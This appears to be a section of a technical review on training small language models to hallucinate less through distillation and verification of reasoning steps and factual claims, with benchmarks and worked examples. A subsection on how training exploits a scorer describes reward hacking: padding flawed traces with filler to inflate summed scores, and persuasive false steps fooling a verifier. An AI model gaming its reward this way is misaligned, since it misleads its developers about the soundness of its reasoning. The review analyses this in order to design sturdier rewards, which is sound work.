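On-policy distillation also seems poorly suited to teaching facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports a controlled test in which four student models were each trained with one teacher that had an artificial skill and another that had facts the student had never seen. After three passes through 20,000 prompts, more than 95% of the students' attempts at the skill were exactly right, but accuracy never rose above about 30% when the answer depended on the unseen facts. The remaining errors were concentrated in the digits that could only be determined from those facts. The teacher predicted these digits confidently,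 while the student kept spreading its probability over candidates it couldn't distinguish.

A similar limit applies to reasoning. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small students before and after on-policy distillation, in 27 combinations of training method, student size and benchmark. In all 27, the trained student's success rate on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems that the original student had solved at least once in many attempts. The gains came from problems the student could already solve sometimes. So a student that never gets a type of derivation right probably needs to see a correct one, because scoring its attempts is unlikely to be enough.

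The strongest teacher is not always the best one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-weight teacher trained with reinforcement learning guided a 1.7-billion-weight student significantly worse than a teacher of the student's own size did. The same pattern appears when students train on finished traces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which small students learned more from weaker teachers' short reasoning than from a leading model's long traces.

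The teacher can be a copy of the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that give the copy a solution, a demonstration or feedback, and use the copy's predictions to train the student, which doesn't receive the extra material. A developer with a good step checker could include the checker's comments in that feedback.

A weaker teacher can also hold a student back, because the standard score penalises the student wherever it is more confident than the teacher, even if it is right. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply the teacher's guidance only to tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student does. Together with several other changes, this gave the best average on twelve benchmarks of text, image and audio reasoning, about 2 points ahead of the next-best method. But the rule can leave hallucinations uncorrected, because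 it also removes the teacher's guidance where the student is confidently wrong. In the fraction example, the student gave "cancels" 60% and the teacher 1%, so the teacher's guidance would no longer correct it. The correction would have to come from the method's other rewards, which depend on the final answer and on whether the reasoning raises the probability the teacher gives to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues did not measure hallucination, so the size of this effect is unknown.

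### Learning to look things up

A student that can search doesn't need to store the chemist's birthday. The developer can have the teacher answer questions with a search tool and a program for running code, record the whole process, and train the student on the record. The student then learns when to search, what to search for and how to use the result.

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) compares students trained to use tools with students trained on ordinary reasoning traces. Before training, most of the small models couldn't use the tools, and often wrote code that was wrong or couldn't be parsed. Only the largest, with 7 billion weights, could use them from instructions alone. After training, the tool-using students outperformed the others at every size, particularly on kinds of questions not seen in training. They matched or beat students two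 to four times larger that had trained on reasoning alone.

Access to search results explains only part of the tool users' advantage. When the researchers gave retrieved documents to the reasoning-trained students, their factual answers improved but were still worse than the tool users', and their mathematics sometimes got worse. A student that has learned to search can look up one fact, find that it needs another, and search again, which a fixed set of documents doesn't allow.

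This is good evidence that distilling tool use makes a small model's factual answers more accurate. The comparison reports only accuracy, though, so it doesn't quite show that the model hallucinates less. Search also changes the kind of error to watch for. In HalluHard, even a leading model with search often cited real papers that did not support its claims, and a small student may well interpret its sources less accurately.

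### What speaks for each choice

Finished traces work with any teacher whose text the developer may use, even if the developer can access nothing else from it. They are also the only option that allows a verifier to check everything before the student learns from it. Their weakness is that the teacher's guesses are worded as confidently as its knowledge.

Soft labels keep some of the uncertainty that finished text leaves out, and they greatly improved reasoning in the OLMo-2 experiments. But the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models need compatible vocabularies, which rules out many teacher-student pairs. A step checker also can't pass or fail a soft label, since a 40% probability for "March" is neither true nor false. For facts the student is meant to memorise, labels from reliable text seem better.

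On-policy distillation makes most sense for a student that already solves a type of problem some of the time and needs to do so more reliably. It does little to teach the student facts it lacks. The teacher has to run throughout training, which takes more compute than generating traces once.

If the aim is fewer false facts, the strongest case is for teaching the student to search, provided that it will have a search tool when deployed. The search record also lets a verifier compare the student's claim with the page the student found, which it can't do if the student gives only an answer such as "3 March".

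Training on verified steps can therefore sensibly start with finished traces that include the working for derivations and the searches for factual questions. Once the student gets some of the problems right, training can move on to corrections of its own attempts. This order is a judgement drawn from separate experiments, none of which compared all four options on the same student. Only the small study of news summaries used detectors built to find hallucination.

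## Checking the steps of a derivation

Each step of a derivation should follow from the question and the steps before it, so a verifier can check most steps without searching for sources. Some verifiers, such as calculators, rely on almost no unchecked assumptions, while others rely on a language model's assessment.

In *Verify to Amplify*, a theoretical paper, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) call it a soundness error when a verifier accepts a false step and a completeness error when it rejects a true one. They argue that soundness errors usually do more harm, because later reasoning builds on the false step. After a wrong rejection, the developer can ask the model to try again. But a verifier that rejects every doubtful step may leave very little to train on.

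### Rules and calculations

A program that evaluates 5 + 5 × 5 will always reject the answer "50". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends such checks wherever the task allows them, because they take almost no compute and always give the same answer the same score.

A calculator checks only the equation, though. It would accept the second step of the trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64, because 16/64 does equal 1/4, and it would miss the false rule. To check the reasons too, the developer has to make the model write them in a form that a program can read.

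*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) does this for the medical task of judging how likely a clinical trial is to be biased. Published guidelines break this judgement into fixed questions. For randomisation, the model must decide whether the trial report describes the method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups probably differed at the start. A rule then turns the answers into a rating. For example, an unreported method means moderate risk, and a non-random one means high risk.

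The reward adds up points for each step and for the final rating:

reward = Σ (a × right question + b × right answer) + right final rating

Here a and b are fixed weights, and "right question" means that the model took the step the guidelines require at that point.

A model with 7 billion weights rated 81.5% of cases correctly on the main test when it was rewarded only for the final rating. Adding the step rewards raised this to 87.9%. The gains were smaller on two other test sets, at 2.1 and 3.9 points. With step rewards alone, the model reached only 40.2%, so they worked only as a supplement to the final reward. After training on both, the model's rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases. Pronesti and colleagues give no such figure for the model trained on final ratings alone, so it is unclear how much the step rewards improved the reasoning itself.

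The check also depends partly on a language model. Llama 3.1 405B was given the correct final rating and asked to justify it, and its justifications supplied the answer key for the intermediate questions. Two master's students checked 20 of these traces and found 96.7% of the labels correct. Where the key is wrong, the program will penalise a true step every time. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar design, with a verifier that extracts the claims in a trace and compares them with known correct answers.

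### Proof checkers

A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of formal logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses two such tools, Z3 and Isabelle, to label individual steps instead of whole solutions.

Suppose a trace contains the premises "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet", followed by the conclusion "It rained". A solver such as Z3 can search for a case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds one, a dry day with a wet street, so the step is invalid. A step is valid if no such case exists.

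The weak point is translating each step into formal symbols, which a person or a model has to do because teachers mostly write traces in ordinary language. If the translation changes "some" to "all", the checker will correctly verify the wrong statement. The paper avoids this by starting from problems that are already formal and using the labels to train a model that scores steps.

A proof checker also doesn't check whether the premises are true. "All chemists were born in March, and Marie Curie was a chemist, so she was born in March" is a valid argument, although she was born in November.

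### Human labels

People can judge steps written in ordinary language. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind OpenAI's 2023 result on process supervision, which used such judgments. Labellers read solutions from a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were misleading but technically valid. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems.

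A scorer learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mainly chose to label solutions with wrong answers that their current scorer rated highly. In smaller tests, this made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

A process-supervised scorer was trained on the step labels, and an outcome-supervised scorer on final answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each scorer selected the solution it rated highest for each problem. The process-supervised scorer selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised scorer and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

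This comparison was not quite fair, because the two scorers learned from different solutions. In a second, smaller experiment, the large process-supervised scorer labelled the same solutions for both methods, and process supervision gave better results at every training set size. Process supervision also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

These results are evidence that step labels produce a better scorer. They don't show that a model trained with that scorer writes fewer false steps, because Lightman and colleagues never used the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they counted right answers rather than sound derivations.

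### Estimates from continuations

Having people label each step is expensive, so many developers estimate the labels with a model. The model receives the question and the trace up to a given step, then finishes the solution several times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the known correct answer.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 20 pencils, and the question is how many remain. The right answer is 96 − 20 = 76, but the trace begins "12 × 8 = 86". Of eight completions of this trace, two continue from 86 and answer 66, and the other six recalculate the product and answer 76. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so it scores 6/8 = 0.75 although it is false.

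The score measures how often the model recovers from the mistake, so the same false step would score higher with a stronger model. A true step at the start of a hard problem can score much lower, at 0.25 if only two of eight completions succeed. In the fraction trace, the model doesn't need to recover because cancelling the sixes already gives the correct answer, 1/4. Nearly every completion will be right, and the score will be close to 1.

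Eight completions give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. A step with a true rate of 50% will get at least six successes about one time in seven. The method also needs many completions, 80 for a trace with ten steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a version that needs fewer completions because it uses binary search to find the first error. If completions from the middle of the trace still succeed, the search moves to the second half. For 16 steps, this takes about four rounds of completions instead of 16.

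*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares scorers trained on different labels, using two tests. In ProcessBench, the scorer must find the first false step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is accuracy on faulty solutions and b is accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the scorer picks the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer is checked.

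| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd, an open dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding false steps, even though it used the least data. The scorer trained on the researchers' own continuation labels was slightly better at picking right answers. That second test doesn't penalize a scorer for approving bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, so a developer who relied on it to choose a scorer could end up with one that misses false steps. None of the four scorers picked right answers more often than taking the most common answer did, which was right 66.2% of the time.

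Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which the completions and the model judge agreed about where the first error was. About 40% remained, and a scorer trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The scorer did best when a step counted as correct if at least one of its eight completions succeeded. That rule would accept the false pencil step, but stricter rules made the scorer worse, probably because they reject too many correct steps in hard problems.

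### The model's own probability of the right answer

Another signal needs no extra completions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, split each trace into segments. After each one, they append the right answer and read off the probability that the model gives it. A segment's score is the change in that probability:

score of segment k = P(right answer after segment k) − P(right answer after segment k − 1)

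In the earlier fraction trace, the model might give 1/4 a probability of 0.30 at the start, 0.35 after noting that both numbers contain a 6, and 0.95 after cancelling the sixes (these numbers are invented). The true remark then scores 0.05 and the false step scores 0.60, because the signal measures how useful a step was for reaching the answer, and a false step can be very useful. If the developer adds up the scores, the middle values cancel and the total is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, which depends only on the first and last probabilities.

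Wang and colleagues added these scores to the usual outcome reward. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 43.6% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 51.2% to 52.3% for one with 7 billion. Traces also became 11% to 14% shorter. They observed that segments lowering the probability often contained hallucinations, repetition or detours. A low score may therefore be a good reason to inspect a step, though a high score doesn't show that the step is true.

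The path faithfulness reward, from Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, compares a trace with a reference chain of reasoning. The model writes several candidate chains after seeing the right answer, and a program keeps the one that makes this answer most probable. A later attempt is then scored step by step:

step score = max over t of [log P(reference from t onwards, given the reasoning so far) − log P(the same text, with that reasoning masked)]

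"Faithfulness" here means that the reasoning makes the rest of the reference more likely. Nobody checks whether the reference is true, and a model that knows the answer can invent a justification for it. In the combined version of the reward, the step scores apply only when every attempt at a question fails, so a right answer with a false step still gets full credit.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained on labels for individual reasoning steps, which can come from people or any other source, and then scores new steps. Zhang and colleagues built theirs by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number after each step. Scoring a whole trace takes one pass through the model and needs no answer key.

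Some newer scorers write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a scorer of this kind, trained on 8,000 step labels, outperformed conventional ones trained on about 100 times more data. Generating the written checks takes more computation per trace.

The ProcessBench results below, from January 2025, compare process reward models with general models prompted to judge the steps. The middle columns give the share of faulty solutions in which the model located the first error, for school problems and for olympiad-level problems.

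| Verifier | School problems | Olympiad problems | Average F1, four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B scorer trained on PRM800K | 53.1% | 29.8% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0% | 55.2% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7% | 64.8% | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70.0% | 45.2% | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as judge | 88.9% | 74.8% | 87.9 |

These models are old, and the best models of 2026 probably score higher. There are also harder tests now. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) cites one of them, Hard2Verify, an October 2025 benchmark for open-ended problems in advanced mathematics.

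The most relevant cases for filtering a teacher's traces are solutions that reach the right answer but contain a false step, and ProcessBench has 521 of these. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that their 72-billion-parameter scorer located the error in 66% of them and their 7-billion-parameter scorer in 56%. A scorer trained on PRM800K located it in 33%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels in 4%.

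Suppose 300 of 1,000 traces with correct answers contain a false step, which is within the range Ding and colleagues found. A verifier that catches 66% of these lets 102 through. If it also rejects a fifth of the sound traces, it keeps 560 of those. The share of flawed traces in the training data then falls by about half, from 30% to 15%. The actual share could be somewhat lower, because a filter only has to detect that a trace contains an error, not locate the first one.

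### Sorting false steps by type

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a step. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, trained six scorers, one for each type of error:

- **Context:** the step contradicts information in the question.
- **Logic:** it contradicts an earlier step.
- **Instructions:** it ignores what the user asked for.
- **Calculation:** it gets a sum wrong.
- **Fact:** it contradicts something known about the world.
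- **Fabrication:** it makes a claim that no one can verify.

Few datasets label errors this finely, so the researchers had Llama-3-70B insert each type into correct solutions. They then used the scorers to choose among 64 solutions per problem. With scorers built on LongFormer, a small language model, the six together picked a right answer for 94% of school problems, while a single scorer trained on the same data without the type labels did so for 89%. On harder problems the figures were 57% and 54%. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than those a teacher model makes naturally.

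Prompted general models were better than the small scorers at spotting inserted false facts and fabrications. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater knowledge. A developer could therefore use a small scorer for logical errors and send factual claims to a verifier with access to sources.

### How training exploits a scorer

A scorer that works well on ordinary traces can fail once a model trains against it. Training makes high-scoring steps more likely, including false steps that the scorer wrongly rates as true. As these become more common, the scorer is applied to text unlike its training data. Balcan and colleagues designed their theory to account for this shift, and their verifier keeps learning from new traces.

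The formula that combines the step scores can create a simpler loophole. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a sound step, 0.1 to a false step, and 0.95 to harmless filler such as "Let us reread the question."

| Trace | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Two sound steps, one false | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus seven lines of filler | 8.55 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

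If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model gets the highest reward by padding a flawed trace with extra steps. Taking the mean nearly hides the false step. *Stop Summation* (2025) recommends the minimum, which padding can't raise. But the minimum depends heavily on one score, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that the mean works better than the minimum or the sum for selecting traces, because one misjudged step matters less. None of these formulas helps when the scorer gives a high score, such as 0.9, to a false but persuasive step.

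*PRIME* (2026) rewards a model only if its final answer is right and a verifier also finds the reasoning sound. This limits how much the model can gain by fooling the verifier, because a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing its steps look. The model can still gain this way when its answer is right but its reasoning is flawed.

Unreliable step scores may be worse than none. In the medical experiment, Pronesti and colleagues also tried adding scores from two neural judges to the outcome reward. Accuracy was 78.2% and 76.8%, below the 81.5% for the outcome reward alone, although they describe this as an improvement. The decline doesn't prove that the model exploited the judges, since ordinary scoring errors could have the same effect.

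### Judges that are themselves checked

Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. For these, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and gives a score, and its reward is

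1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier can receive full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if it lists faults that don't exist, so the verifier can hallucinate too. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such reviews. It judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the score, and they multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

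The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Better evidence comes from the mathematicians who graded the final system's proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. This took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof.

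In the last two rounds of training, the system also replaced the human labellers. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a fault. If enough confirmed reviews gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no review found a genuine fault, it received 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But repeated reviews can't reveal an error the verifier always misses, so a developer would still need people to check some of the proofs that pass.

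A separate verifier matters because when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The verifier scores the proof as a whole, so a developer who wants to know which step is false has to read the written review.

In practice, a developer can run the cheap, strict checks first and use a model judge for the steps that no program can read.

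| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and calculations | Almost nothing per check, but someone must write the rules | Calculations and tasks with fixed steps | Accepts a true result with a false reason |
| Proof checker | Low per check, high for translation | Steps in formal language | Verifies a mistranslated step |
| Human labels | Highest | Any step the labeller understands | Misses subtle errors |
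| Continuations | Several completions per step | Questions with a known answer | Passes false steps that the model recovers from |
| Probability of the right answer | Little beyond ordinary training | Questions with a known answer | Rewards false steps that lead to the answer |
| Process reward model | Labels once, then one pass per trace | Problems similar to its training data | Approves persuasive false steps, especially once a model trains against it |
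| Checked model judge | Many reviews per proof | Proofs in ordinary language | Invents faults, or misses the same error every time |

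## Checking factual claims

To check a factual claim, a verifier needs evidence from outside the reasoning trace. A proof checker can't determine, for example, whether cri-du-chat syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, involves chromosome 5 or chromosome 7. One sentence can mix true and false claims, so the verifier first has to split it into individual claims.

### From one sentence to four verdicts

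Suppose a question describes a newborn with a high-pitched cry and unusual facial features, and asks which chromosome has a deletion. A teacher model correctly identifies cri-du-chat syndrome, then writes: "It results from a deletion on chromosome 7 and typically causes a high-pitched cry, a small head and widely spaced eyes."

A verifier can turn this step into a training signal in five stages:

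1. Split the sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Restore the context each claim needs. Here "it" becomes "cri-du-chat syndrome", and "typically" stays with each of the symptoms.
3. Find evidence about each claim.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Combine the verdicts into a signal for the whole step.

| Claim with its context | Evidence from a medical reference | Verdict |
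|---|---|---|
| Cri-du-chat syndrome results from a deletion on chromosome 7. | The deletion is on chromosome 5. | Contradicted |
| Cri-du-chat syndrome typically causes a high-pitched cry. | The cry is its best-known sign. | Supported |
| Cri-du-chat syndrome typically causes a small head. | A small head is a common sign. | Supported |
| Cri-du-chat syndrome typically causes widely spaced eyes. | Widely spaced eyes are a common sign. | Supported |

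If the verifier skipped the second stage, it would search for a disorder that "results from a deletion on chromosome 7". It could find Williams syndrome, which does result from such a deletion, and accept the false claim.

Some claims are about the patient, and the evidence for them is in the question. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a trace that includes a made-up result for AFP, a protein that some tumours produce, but still ends with the correct diagnosis. A textbook can't expose this error, so the verifier has to compare the trace with the patient's description.

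The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to take the share of supported claims, which is 75% here. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this score for biographies, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes an open-source version. Both give every claim equal weight, which is too lenient for this example because the only false claim is the one that answers the question. A stricter rule rejects a step if the evidence contradicts any of its claims.

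A trace can also contain a false claim and later correct it, like the earlier example that first placed Mount Everest in Arizona. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, allow for such corrections by combining two scores:

combined score = λ × score for the whole trace + (1 − λ) × lowest step score

If the Everest trace got 0.9 as a whole and 0.1 for its worst step, equal weights (λ = 0.5) would give a combined score of 0.5. The tests covered only mathematics. For a student that will train on the complete text, the lowest step score seems the safer guide, because the student could still learn from the false sentence about Arizona.

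### Wikipedia and web search

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers to rate each claim by whether English Wikipedia supported it, not by whether it was true. Rating individual claims instead of whole sentences mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

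Their automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether they support each claim. It estimated a system's overall score with an error below 2%, but more than 2% of its verdicts could still be wrong, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel in the total. Suppose Wikipedia supports 60 of 100 claims. A checker that rejects 10 of those and accepts 10 of the other 40 still reports 60%, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. These errors don't cancel when the verdicts are used as a training signal, because each verdict affects a particular step.

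Web search covers far more than Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares two search-based checkers with the majority verdict of three people who could use the whole internet. SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84.5% of claims, while BAFE, a newer checker, agreed on 89.3% with one search per claim instead of five. The paper suggests that BAFE may do better because extra results can distract the judging model. SAFE also did worse than HalluHard's judge in Fan and colleagues' comparison.

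SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, so checking 10,000 traces at that price would cost about $4,900.

### Medical guidelines and textbooks

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) checked medical reasoning against a smaller and more reliable library. For each question, a program retrieved 100 documents from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, textbooks, the reference work StatPearls and a collection on rare diseases. A second program kept the 32 most relevant, and the judging model received as many of those as fit into 3,072 tokens.

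The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked each step as right or wrong. It received the correct answer, with instructions to reject explanations that didn't match it. Yun and colleagues then trained a process reward model with 8 billion weights on these labels. This model uses the retrieved documents and the trace but doesn't need the answer, and it gives each trace the score of its lowest-scoring step. Labelling the training data cost about $20.

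In one example, a trace attributed excess amniotic fluid to a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract. According to a retrieved document, this blockage leads to too little fluid, and the model's scores fell sharply from that step onwards. Scorers without documents rated the same step fairly highly.

To compare the labels with expert opinion, two senior medical students marked 180 steps, and a physician settled their disagreements. A correlation of 1 between the labels and the final marks would mean perfect agreement.

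| Source of step labels | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Share of continuations that reach the right answer | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| At least one continuation reaches the right answer | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The continuation labels did much worse on hard questions, where they tend to mark sound early steps as incorrect. But the 180 steps came from only six questions, and the experts also had to reject any step that relied on an earlier serious error, even if its own claim was true. The correlations are therefore only a rough guide to how well the judge detects false claims.

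### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them, such as a disease and its symptoms. A program can use one to check a claim by looking for the matching relation. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, instead used one to guide the writing of traces:

1. GPT-4o picked out the medical terms in a question and its known answer.
2. A program matched the terms to entries in PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph.
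3. It found the shortest paths between them. One path led from difficulty walking through ataxia (poor coordination) to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour.
4. GPT-4o chose up to three relevant paths for each pair of terms and wrote an explanation based on them.
5. GPT-4o then tried to answer the question from the explanation alone, and the researchers discarded the explanation if the answer was wrong.

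The last stage cut about 45,000 explanations to 32,682. It is a form of outcome supervision, so explanations with false steps can pass it. No stage of the pipeline compares the finished sentences with the graph.

The matching can also lose detail. In one case the program matched "bilateral optic disc swelling" to the broader entry "abnormality of the optic disc", and a relation that holds for the broad term may not hold for the specific one. About 10,000 of the original 55,000 questions were excluded because the question or answer had no suitable term, for example when the answer was a number.

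Doctors in seven specialties compared MedReason's explanations with traces from an earlier medical dataset, on more than 25 questions per specialty. In every specialty, the doctors preferred MedReason overall, and the gastroenterologists chose it every time. This is good evidence that its explanations were better, but the doctors didn't count errors, so the share of false steps remains unknown.

### KDCM's "distillation chain"

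*KDCM: Reducing Hallucination in LLMs through Explicit Reasoning Structures* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) does not appear to test whether distillation with checked steps reduces hallucination, though its title suggests a direct answer. The paper describes no student model, training data or training loss, and nothing in it indicates that the weights of the models used, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.3, changed. Its "knowledge distillation chain" is a model writing intermediate reasoning before it answers. The new component is program code in the prompt, which guides the model through a knowledge graph while it works on a question.

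The results are HIT@k scores. HIT@k is the share of questions for which a right answer appears among the model's top k answers. If the right answer is second on the list, the question counts towards HIT@3 and HIT@5 but not HIT@1. A longer list can only add right answers, so HIT@5 can never be lower than HIT@1. These are the scores with the code component:

| Dataset | HIT@1 | HIT@3 | HIT@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
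| WebQSP | 99.33% | 97.38% | 95.28% |
| CWQ | 97.86% | 98.03% | 96.20% |
| GSM8K | 98.23% | 95.14% | 95.47% |
| MWP | 98.19% | 96.78% | 95.08% |
| Dr. SPIDER | 94.10% | 93.22% | 92.18% |

HIT@5 is below HIT@1 in every row, which is impossible if all three scores come from the same ranked lists. Only one of the ten rows in the paper's main table, which cover results with and without the code, has its scores in a possible order. Hao and colleagues call the metrics standard and give no other definition, so the numbers are probably wrong or mislabelled.

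The reported average gain of 15.6 points in HIT@1 from adding the code excludes Dr. SPIDER, where the gain was smallest. Including it would lower the average to 14.1.

HIT scores count only right answers, so even correct scores would not show that the model made fewer false statements. Hao and colleagues did not count false claims or abstentions, so KDCM is not evidence that distillation reduces hallucination, with or without checked steps.

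*MedJudgeRAG* describes a method that does train a student with a knowledge graph, built from retrieved documents. The student learns from a teacher's traces to judge the evidence for each option in a medical multiple-choice question. The method outperformed ordinary retrieval on two benchmarks, but these again measure whether the chosen option is right.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Several of these studies measure a verifier by how often it agrees with people, which can be misleading when most claims are true. Two separate rates are more useful:

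catch rate = false claims flagged ÷ all false claims

false alarm rate = true claims flagged ÷ all true claims

Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true. A verifier that passes every claim agrees with a perfect expert 90% of the time, but its catch rate is zero. A verifier that flags 80 of the 100 false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, yet it agrees with the expert only 89% of the time.

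Verifiers can be compared on both rates using Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. It has 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct reasoning trace and a copy in which language models inserted errors. Physicians from a group of 86 then reviewed the step labels. The table gives the rates for steps in the altered traces. The rates marked "about" for GPT-5.4 and Med-PRM were calculated from the other published scores.

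| Verifier | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar altered traces | 75.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 79.0% | about 26% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | about 60% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Meditron3-8B as judge | 9.7% | 3.6% |

QwQ-32B has the highest catch rate, but only because it rejects nearly everything. Med-PRM has a similar problem, although a test without retrieved documents would understate its ability. The prompted judges had to rely on their own recall, so they could accept a false claim that they would have written themselves.

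The trained Qwen3-8B model has the best balance, but it had the advantage of training on the same kinds of inserted errors. It caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 67.2% of those with a false medical fact. It also caught fewer errors in model-written traces (69.1%) than in expert-written ones (81.3%), and developers should expect results closer to the lower figure when checking a teacher's output. The best scorer trained on mathematics caught only 31.7% of the medical errors.

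In a sample of 1,000 questions, two physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of the steps in the altered traces. Some of a verifier's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the expert labels or reasonable differences of opinion.

The rule for combining claims changes both rates. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 18.5% of steps with four true claims (1 − 0.95⁴). Rejecting a step for a single flagged claim therefore requires a very low false alarm rate per claim.

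### How factual checks fail

The most common mistake is to treat missing evidence as proof that a claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that their freelancers had marked as unsupported. Only 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were marked as unsupported based on the whole page, often because it didn't mention the fact. Three were labelled incorrectly. For example, Wikipedia does say that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but on the newspaper's page, not his.

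Some claims are more doubtful than others when a source doesn't mention them. An actress's page would probably mention a part in *Cleopatra*, but an actor's page could easily leave out his donations to charity. A verifier should therefore keep "contradicted" and "no evidence found" as separate verdicts. Otherwise it will penalise true claims about obscure subjects most, because sources contain less about them.

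A source can also be wrong or out of date. One of the 30 claims matched a false sentence in Wikipedia, which credited a film with several awards when a table showed only one. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o dismissed early steroids as a treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, and they cite a 2024 guideline that contradicts this claim. A verifier with only older documents might have accepted it.

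Checking claims separately also misses errors in how they fit together. Consider this trace about the newborn:

1. Williams syndrome causes distinctive facial features.
2. Williams syndrome results from a deletion on chromosome 7.
3. This newborn has distinctive facial features.
4. The deletion is therefore on chromosome 7.

The first three steps are true, but many disorders cause distinctive facial features, and the high-pitched cry points to cri-du-chat syndrome. Even if a fact checker passes those three steps, the inference to the fourth needs a separate check. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to look up. Even after training, Zheng and colleagues' model caught only 53.4% of missing prerequisites and 68.8% of missing safety checks.

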